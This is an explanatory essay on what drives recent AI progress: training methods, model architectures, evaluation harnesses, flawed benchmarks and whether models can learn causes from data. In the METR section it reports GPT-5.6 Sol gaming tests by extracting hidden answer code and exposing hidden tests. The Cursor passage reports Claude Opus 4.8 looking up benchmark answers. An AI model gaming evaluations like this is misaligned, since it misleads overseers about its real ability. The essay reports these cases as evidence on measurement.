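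DeepSeek first trains separate copies of the model to specialise in mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions, each on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. A single model then learns from all of them by distillation. It writes text, the specialists supply their probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards theirs. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear gains from reinforcement learning over a long run, meaning that each time the effort was multiplied by the same factor, the model improved by about the same amount.

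### Longer reasoning before an answer

A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, because every token passes through the same number of layers. It can do more computation on a problem by writing out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. To multiply 47 by 38, for example, a model can write that 47 × 40 is 1,880 and 47 × 2 is 94, then subtract to get 1,786. Each line becomes part of the input for the next.

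OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes GPT-4 as able to use such reasoning productively. That ability led OpenAI to train for it directly, which produced the reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that decides when to answer quickly and when to think for longer.

Training and longer reasoning usually come together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested them separately. An open model with 32 billion weights first solved 8 of the 30 problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, then 15 after training on 1,000 worked solutions. Without training it further, they made the model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. It then solved 17, which is a small improvement on a set of 30 problems. Training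 brought the larger gain, but some of that gain also depended on reasoning at answer time, because the worked solutions had taught the model to write longer solutions.

When DeepSeek let V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, think for longer, it reached similar results to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks. It still did worse on tests of knowledge, because extra thinking cannot easily recover a fact that the weights do not contain.

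### The software around the model

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gave its Kimi K3 model up to 24 hours in an isolated computing environment to speed up programs for graphics chips. The model could write a program, time it and revise it. Without a harness, it could only have proposed changes, and GPT-3's original users would have had to run any code themselves. For one web-search test, the developer's site, Kimi, also describes software that compacts the conversation at 300,000 tokens so the model can keep working.

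But how well a harness works depends partly on how the model was trained. Moonshot trained K3 with its earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, and warns that the model's output can become highly unstable if the harness does not return that reasoning. The same weights can therefore look much weaker in software that does not match their training.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

GPT-3 uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of weights with many smaller networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run.

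K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion per token, choosing 16 of 896 experts, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. It has 16 times as many weights as GPT-3 but uses about 60 per cent as many per token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion of about 1 trillion.

Running only some of the weights on each token is mainly a way to save compute. A developer with enough compute to run all the weights on every token would probably do at least as well with an ordinary network of the same total size. In practice, developers use the saved compute to build larger models, which can store more knowledge, so the technique indirectly makes models more capable.

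### Cheaper attention

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text. Each attention operation requires about 2 million comparisons for a text of 2,048 tokens and about 500 billion for one of 1 million tokens. The model must also store information about every earlier token in a key-value cache. GPT-3 already restricted some of its attention layers to save computation, and recent developers have gone much further.

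*DeepSeek-V4* describes two methods that are used together. Compressed Sparse Attention merges the stored entries for groups of neighbouring tokens, then uses only the merged entries most relevant to the current token. Heavily Compressed Attention merges larger groups but uses all the merged entries. For a text of 1 million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per new token and 10 per cent of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed.

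DeepSeek's next version goes further by sharing part of the cache between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes a network in which most tokens of the user's text skip part of the computation, so it uses 8 billion weights per token when processing that text and 16 billion when generating a response.

These changes reduce the computing resources a model needs, but do not by themselves make it reason better. They can even lose information, since a compressed entry cannot preserve everything about the tokens it represents. DeepSeek argues, however, that the resources needed to process long texts had become an obstacle to longer reasoning and longer tasks. A reasoning model that can take ten times as many steps may solve problems it could not solve before.

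### Hybrids with recurrent layers

Some developers have brought back recurrence, the running summary that transformers replaced. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the text becomes. The other 24 use full attention, which can look back at individual tokens. The survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Moonshot found the best compromise in an earlier model was about three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

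K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 update, keeps the 69 recurrent layers but changes the other 24, which now select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token. This still reduces computation, which also seems to be Moonshot's main reason for using recurrence. The best evidence that recurrence has other benefits comes from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Olmo Hybrid* replaced three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights, with recurrent ones and kept most of the training the same. The replaced layers had attended only to nearby tokens.

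Each new layer keeps a table of numbers, S, and updates it with every token:

S_new = α·S_old·(I − 2β·k·kᵀ) + v·kᵀ

Here k and v are vectors that the layer computes from the token, with k of length 1. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old table survives, and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The rule can represent a swap. Let (1, 0) mean that a ball is under the left of two cups and (0, 1) that it is under the right one. If k = (1/√2, −1/√2), v = 0, and α and β are almost 1, the update turns (1, 0) into approximately (0, 1), and a second swap turns it back.

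Tracking a ball hidden under one of several cups through a long series of swaps is hard for a transformer with a fixed number of layers, because it processes all the tokens in parallel while the swaps have to happen in order. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. But a transformer can also get around the difficulty by writing down the ball's position after each swap, so longer reasoning and recurrence can partly replace each other.

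The hybrid also learned ordinary material faster. It needed 49 per cent fewer training tokens to match Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 35 per cent fewer to match its error in predicting web text. These savings correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 2 and 1.5. Later comparisons are harder to interpret because the team changed some settings. On a test using 64,000-token texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. When both used the same method of adapting to long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9, so less than half of the difference came from the new layers alone.

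Recurrence therefore seems to add some ability and save memory, at least at this size. But like the transformer before it, the hybrid is a new design and still a statistical learner.

### Connections between layers

Other changes affect how information passes from one layer to the next. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. As the total grows, each layer's share shrinks, an effect the Kimi team calls dilution (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). Kimi K3's Attention Residuals let a layer draw selectively on earlier outputs. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka identifies this as the only change in K3 that is not mainly meant to improve efficiency. It improves quality slightly but consistently and adds about 4 per cent to the cost of training.

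DeepSeek instead carries several running totals in parallel and mixes them between layers. Unrestricted mixing made training unstable because it could amplify signals at every layer. A signal that grew by 10 per cent in each of sixty layers would end up about 300 times as large. DeepSeek therefore requires the numbers in each row and each column of the mixing matrix to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that mixing averages the signals and cannot amplify them. For example, a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns totals of 10 and 2 into 7.6 and 4.4.

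The benefit of such a change may depend on the training that goes with it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that changing the connections in one of Alibaba's Qwen models made training more stable, which sped up learning by allowing larger weight changes and bigger batches of text. The Qwen team also found design choices that looked equally good after training on text prediction but performed differently in later evaluations, so an early, low-compute test would have missed the difference.

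None of these reports fully separates the effects of design from those of training. Moonshot says K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but attributes the improvement to design, training methods and data together.

### What the closed developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their leading models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the model as transformer-style but withheld further details of its architecture, citing competition and safety. Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers. Anthropic has said less about Claude's structure, although in 2025 its researchers studied one of the smaller Claude models with methods made for transformers.

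The claim that the newest closed models still build on the transformer is therefore partly an inference. One reason to believe it is that open-weight models with known designs are not far behind. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by three to six months on reasoning, and Moonshot says that K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. If the closed companies had a radically better design, the gap might be larger. This is not conclusive, because open developers can narrow a gap by training on the outputs of closed models, and a closed company could have added recurrent layers like K3's without disclosing it.

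OpenAI's account of its methods also supports this view. Pachocki describes modern AI development as building a large computer, using it to train a model to predict a very large collection of data, and then drawing out the model's abilities with prompts, further training and reinforcement learning. He doesn't mention the structure of the network.

### What OpenAI's perplexity figures measure

Pachocki's essay also included a measure that AI companies usually keep secret. OpenAI tests its base models (models before reinforcement learning and other later training) on text it has kept out of their training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of the company's code. The score is log-perplexity, the same error that training reduces. It is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability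 the model gives to the correct token. A lower score is better, and e raised to minus the score gives a typical value of p.

| Base model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI's model when its mathematical results took off | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

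Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in what the models can do. He says that at a score of about 0.76, a model began to resolve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account but doubts that it establishes a cause, since reasoning training and much else improved over the same period.

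The flat part of the graph is more informative about training. Thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the prediction stage and from the shift to reasoning models. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* suggests a likely explanation, which is that OpenAI may have kept building on older base models. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation.

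These figures support the training view for 2023 to 2025, but a design that needs less compute can make longer reasoning practical without changing perplexity. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower perplexity.

There are doubts about the measurements too. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total error on a text is 90, its average error is 0.90 when the text is divided into 100 tokens and 1.00 when it is divided into 90, so a new tokenizer can change the score without changing how well the model predicts. Taylor and McCoy propose a correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact, and thezvi, who doubts it, notes that the amount of test data is small.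 Microsoft has made one direct comparison, using OpenAI's test set and tokenizer. It measured its MAI-2 Base at 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

Even a perfect measurement would not show whether the design had changed, because more computation, better data, a new optimiser and a new kind of layer can all lower the same number. OpenAI does not say how much each contributed. Pachocki says AI systems made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models, but does not specify whether these concerned the network or its training.

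## Why might evaluation matter as much as training?

Before a model can learn from checked answers, someone has to choose the tasks and the scoring rules. Shunyu Yao thinks this choice now limits progress more than a lack of new methods does. Yao worked at OpenAI when he made the argument, and he had helped create two well-known tests of AI agents, SWE-bench and τ-bench.

### Yao's argument

In *The Second Half* (2025), Yao divides AI research into two periods. During the first, researchers competed to invent methods and used tests mainly to prove that those methods worked. When he wrote, the paper that introduced the transformer had more than 160,000 citations, while the report describing the paper's main translation test had about 1,300.

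Yao thinks this period ended when researchers found a recipe that works on many kinds of task. Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm, an environment to practise in and some prior knowledge, and for decades researchers worked mostly on the algorithm. OpenAI then worked hard on environments, trying to turn games and the web into places where an agent could practise. Its agents became very good at particular games but could not transfer what they had learned to other tasks. They lacked prior knowledge, which later models got from predicting huge amounts of text.

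Prior knowledge was not quite enough either. In 2019 Yao built an agent on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It took millions of steps to improve at one game and then could not play another. People do better because they think before they act. They can reason that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest may contain a weapon, using knowledge that applies to many games. Yao argues that once models could reason in words between actions, the choice of algorithm became almost trivial.

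Yao says a specialised method might now improve results on its task by 5 per cent, while the next general reasoning model improves them by 30 per cent without being designed for that task. Harder tests don't help for long, because models built with the same recipe soon solve them. Yet Yao observed in 2025 that systems which beat most people in examinations had barely affected economic output. He calls this the utility problem, and suggests it arises because tests differ from real work in basic ways.

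Most tests leave out the human. The agent receives a complete description of the task, works alone and gets a score. In real use, a customer with a billing problem answers questions and adds details along the way. Being good at asking the right question doesn't improve an agent's score if nobody is there to answer, so τ-bench adds a simulated user.

Tests also score each task independently. A Google engineer who fixes a series of bugs in the same code gets faster as she learns the code. A coding agent usually starts from scratch on each bug, and the test averages the results, so an agent that could learn from the first bug would get no credit for it. Yao says that methods for long-term memory already exist, but that academic researchers lack the tests that would justify using them.

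Some later evidence suggests that ordinary tests miss what matters to users. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026. Lambert notes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that the tiny differences between their headline scores didn't settle which one to use. People found the real differences by working with the models, especially on long tasks.

Yao's argument often fits the training view, since he expects the existing recipe to solve most new tests. But he also wants tests that the recipe fails, so that researchers have to add something new to it. Better evaluation could therefore lead to a new model design.

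### How the score shapes what a model learns

Reinforcement learning gives no direct encouragement to an ability that never affects the score, however useful that ability would be.

Suppose that a coding agent solves half of its tasks. If it spends some of its time writing notes about the code, its chance of solving the current task falls to 48 per cent, but its chance on each later task in the same code rises to 60 per cent. An agent that writes notes during the first of ten tasks can expect this many successes:

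0.48 + 9 × 0.60 = 5.88

Without notes, the agent can expect to complete 5 of the ten tasks. But if the training program rewards each task separately and deletes the notes in between, taking notes only lowers the chance of success from 50 to 48 per cent, so training will slightly discourage it. Rewarding the agent for all ten tasks together would encourage note-taking, with the same network and the same algorithm.

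Some abilities are hard to score. Software can test a program in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether advice to a government was good. Developers can use human ratings instead, but these are less reliable. Models also learn many abilities that nobody scores separately. GPT-3, for instance, learned to translate by predicting text that included translations. So developers can train an ability without a test for it, but they can't use reinforcement learning to improve it directly, and much recent progress came from that stage of training.

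### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much a harness can change the score of an unchanged model. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so blind trial and error scores poorly.

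OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

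ARC Prize had deliberately chosen a standard harness without any provider's special settings. According to The Decoder, it replied that this keeps comparisons fair. It has since published results for both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives scores for OpenAI's next flagship model on unpublished games. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

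| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort without it. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but the two models used different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 for Astra. The better model therefore accounts for about 55 percentage points of the gain, and the change of harness for another 37.

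A harness can also do more than restore a model's memory. The software vendor Agno reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 96 per cent in Agno's own harness. The figure is self-reported and covers only the public games, which anyone building a harness can study in advance. Even so, the same model has now scored 13, 38 and about 96 per cent on those games in three different harnesses.

Astra's play also bears on the debate about explanatory models. ARC Prize found that the model described each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next. When another harness let it run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.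 ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. It accepts that Astra can build causal models of these games, but the games are small and their rules never involve chance. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's full design, so we can't tell from this result whether a standard design was enough.

### Three answers from one set of attempts

Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model has a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure doesn't describe how long the model itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

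Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual agent harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

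The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts by the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far beyond what METR can check. The middle figure has a different weakness, because removing the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

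METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other test results and the general trend, it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate depends partly on the test conditions.

### Does a test create anything?

A critic of Yao could say that all this concerns measurement, not ability. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the better one only revealed what the model could already do. METR's (2024) guidance for testers similarly distinguishes "spurious" failures, which an easy fix removes, from failures that reflect a real limit and have no obvious fix. On this view, better tests can remove spurious failures, but only training or design can remove real ones.

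The critic could add that developers who focus more on tests may get systems that are better only at passing them. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes a public challenge in which participants found loopholes that raised their safety scores without making their AI tools safer. The history of SWE-bench suggests that this danger is serious.

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, together with the project's code. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that experts had checked. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name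 that did not appear in the bug report, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, which left only 2.7 points for measuring further improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the report didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of one problem, the model reproduced the exact fix, including the line numbers.

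OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within five months. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict or that accept incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

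A model that copies an answer may still be able to solve the problem itself. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 per cent, but Cursor found that it had looked up the answer in 63 per cent of its successes, which accounted for about 55 points of the score. When Cursor blocked access to past changes and restricted the internet, the score fell only to 73.0 per cent. The model could therefore probably have solved most of the problems without looking up the answers, although it may have remembered some from training.

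The audits show that a high score can be poor evidence of ability, but they also support Yao's argument. OpenAI says many of the flaws arose because the original reports were part of long exchanges between programmers, who could ask each other what they meant. The test removed the other people and kept only part of the conversation, which reflects the first unrealistic assumption Yao described.

Flawed tests also do more harm in training than in measurement. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the `get_annotation` problem and five are correct, but only one of those happens to use the name the hidden test requires. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so the update makes four correct solutions less probable, along with the three wrong ones. After enough problems like this, the model may get better at guessing what a hidden test contains without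 getting better at programming. The claim that evaluation only reveals ability is therefore wrong for a model that is still learning from its scores, though it holds for a finished one.

### Recognising the first AGI

If developers recognise the first AGI only after they improve their tests, it may differ less from earlier models than its scores suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled without any change to its weights. Similarly, a model that reaches human level on a future test might be one that people had already used for months in a worse harness.

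ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It does not claim that Astra meets this definition, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

A test based on Yao's second suggestion might give an agent several hundred tasks in the same workplace and measure how much it improved. If the agent could pass with only saved notes and summaries, the first AGI could have the same weights as an existing model. If it still failed, that would be a real limit in METR's sense, and developers would have to change the training or the design to overcome it.

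## Can a system learn causes from data alone?

If data could never reveal causes, more training of the current kind would not produce an explanatory model, which would count against the training view. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known argument of this sort in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He wrote that the learning systems of the time worked almost entirely in a statistical mode, so they could not be the basis of human-level AI.

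### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first, seeing, concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, a shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x happened.

Doing concerns the result of an action, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. The probability of a result y after an action x is written P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets x from outside instead of waiting for it to happen. Old sales records don't show how doubling the price would affect sales, because the shop may have raised its prices only when demand was unusually high.

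Imagining means asking what would have happened if the past had been different. For example, given that Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary, what would he earn now if he had finished? Someone who can answer such questions can also answer questions about actions and observations, but the reverse is not generally true.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented drug for which observing patients and intervening in their treatment lead to opposite conclusions. About 74 per cent of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone were given it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody took it. The drug helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors prescribe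 it mainly to people with high blood pressure, which resistant patients usually have, so it mostly reaches the people it helps.

### Two lamps

A smaller example can be worked out exactly. Two lamps, X and Y, are always both on or both off, and each is on half the time. Perhaps a wire runs from X to Y, so that X turns Y on. Or perhaps a hidden sensor controls both lamps and neither affects the other. Let U be a hidden fair coin toss, and let 1 mean "on":

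Wire: X = U, Y = X

Hidden sensor: X = U, Y = U

Switching X on by hand replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. Y is then certain to be 1 with the wire, but with the sensor Y still equals U, so it is 1 half the time.

| | Both on | Both off | Only one on | Y on after someone switches X on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wire** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Hidden sensor** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

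Someone who only watches the lamps will never find out which explanation is right, however long they watch, because every possible record is equally probable under both. Switching X on by hand helps tell the two apart. If Y stays dark even once, there is no wire. If Y lights up ten times out of ten, the result is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable with the wire as with the sensor.

Experiments, similarly, can't always answer questions about imagining, such as whether a patient who died after a treatment would have lived without it. Suppose that half of the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this result fits two situations. The treatment may do nothing, so that half of the patients would recover anyway. Or half may recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it. If a treated patient dies,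 the treatment made no difference in the first situation but killed the patient in the second.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. For almost any system of causes, another system produces exactly the same data at one level but gives a different answer to some question at a higher level. A system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception, and there are no exceptions when the two levels are seeing and doing.

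The proof that observations don't determine the results of actions uses the hidden sensor again. If any variable in a system depends on another, one can build a rival system in which a single hidden variable sets all of them and none affects any other. The rival produces the same observations, but actions have different results. If no variable in the original depends on another, one can build a rival by adding a dependence that leaves the observations unchanged.

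The theorem limits what any learner, whatever its design, can conclude from the data alone. If a program built around diagrams of cause and effect had only the record of the two lamps, it could no more work out the causes than an LLM could. It would need an assumption from outside the data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise say in *Causal Inference* that predicting the effects of interventions requires assumptions that go beyond the analysis of associations.

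With fairly mild assumptions, a system can learn a lot about causes from observation alone. Suppose two people toss coins in separate rooms and a bell rings if either coin lands heads. In the records, the coins are unrelated to each other, but each is related to the bell. If the bell influenced either coin, the two coins would normally be related too. Anyone who assumes that influences don't cancel out exactly can therefore conclude that the bell doesn't affect the coins.

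An assumption of this kind is an inductive bias, and a designer could build it into a system. But training on many earlier problems can also change a network's inductive biases, so the theorem does not show whether the assumption has to come from design or from training.

### What text and practice contain

Pearl argued in 2018 that a system that only optimizes some property of observed data stays at the level of seeing, however sophisticated its objective. That is correct for a record of two lamps. But LLMs learn from text, which includes sentences such as "when the electrician switched on the first lamp, the second stayed dark", as well as reports of medical trials, repair manuals and arguments about who was to blame for an accident.

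Pearl has since accepted this point. In an interview with Amstat News (2023), his co-author Dana Mackenzie asked whether AI programs were still confined to the first level. Pearl replied that the restrictions no longer hold, because the programs learn from text, which may contain information from the other two levels. That removes the strongest version of the argument against LLMs, although a model may still fail to learn this information from its training text.

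Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model acts and observes the results. Bareinboim and colleagues list it as the typical form of machine learning at the level of doing. When a coding agent changes one line of a program and runs the tests again, it is performing an experiment. But it can only experiment on what it can change. It can't raise interest rates to see what happens to unemployment, so for questions like that it depends on what people have written, including their mistakes.

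*Causal Parrots* argues that LLMs cannot be causal, and conjectures that they sometimes seem to be because their training text contains statements about causes. A model can learn which of these statements go together without learning anything about the causes. It could answer "yes" when asked whether smoking causes cancer just because the words often occur together in that order. On this account, an LLM should fail when asked about a causal link that nobody has written about.

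### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested that kind of failure directly in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They asked whether a system could learn to do experiments just by imitating an expert, as someone might learn science from a textbook and then go into a laboratory.

Their simplest task had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in every round. The player could first set each variable once and watch what happened to the others. It then had to make a given variable as large as possible. The researchers trained an agent, whose memory was a type of transformer, to copy the moves of a near-perfect expert. The agent took no actions of its own during training.

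In the training rounds, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test rounds, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent experimented, discovered this new link and used it, whereas an agent that had only memorised links from its training would have ignored D. The agent's reward was close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations.

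Another version had ten variables, only five of which mattered in a given round, and cues indicated which five. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight LLM trained only to predict the next token. The task involved objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties secretly determined the reward. The model could change an object to make it unique in one way, choose it, and see whether that earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could still find the right answer when the third property determined it, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

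None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training data contained the results of an expert's interventions and the agent learned about each new system from its own experiments. Data from an experiment are still experimental when someone else learns from them passively. As Lampinen and colleagues write, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational."

The result is evidence against the claim that imitation can produce only recitation. It is weaker evidence about science in general, because these systems had a few variables, no feedback loops and a short list of possible experiments. In real research, deciding which variables to consider is often the hard part. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies than imitation alone.

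### How to test for recitation

By early 2024, language models had achieved the best published results on some tests of causal reasoning, but researchers disagreed about whether they were really reasoning. High scores can't settle this when the questions are about familiar facts.

A better question would use the invented drug. A tester could give the model the two survival rates, 74 and 32 per cent, with made-up names for the drug and the disease, and ask whether everyone should take the drug. The model should reply that it can't tell from the rates without knowing how doctors chose which patients got the drug. If the tester then supplied the full set of equations, the model should be able to calculate the correct figures, 25 and 40 per cent. Even this would test only whether it can use a causal model that somebody else has provided.

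The tests also differ in what they count as a cause. Zadrozny (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models*, reviews methods for extracting causal information from text and finds several notions of cause in use, from common sense to Aristotle's four causes and Pearl's ladder. Finding the sentence "the frost killed the crop" shows that a model can recognise a causal claim, but not that it can predict the harvest if someone covers the field.

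Interactive games are harder to pass by reciting memorized answers. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games have to discover the rules for themselves, so GPT-6 Astra's success on them is evidence of causal learning at the level of doing.

The games provide less evidence about imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the levels of causal reasoning can merge when causes determine their effects exactly, and the rules of these games involve no chance. A player who wonders what a different move would have done can restart and try it. Joe can't go back to college in 2010 and compare his salaries, so answering questions about him requires something the games don't test.

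### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Two theorems from Google DeepMind address the reverse question of what an agent must have learned if it already performs well.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision after part of its environment has changed. The agent knows what the change is but gets no chance to practise. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To make good decisions at once, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

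"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes the best decision after each of a large set of changes to its environment, an observer can work out the causes in that environment from the agent's decisions alone. The changes include fixing a variable's value, shifting or flipping it, and choosing between such changes at random.

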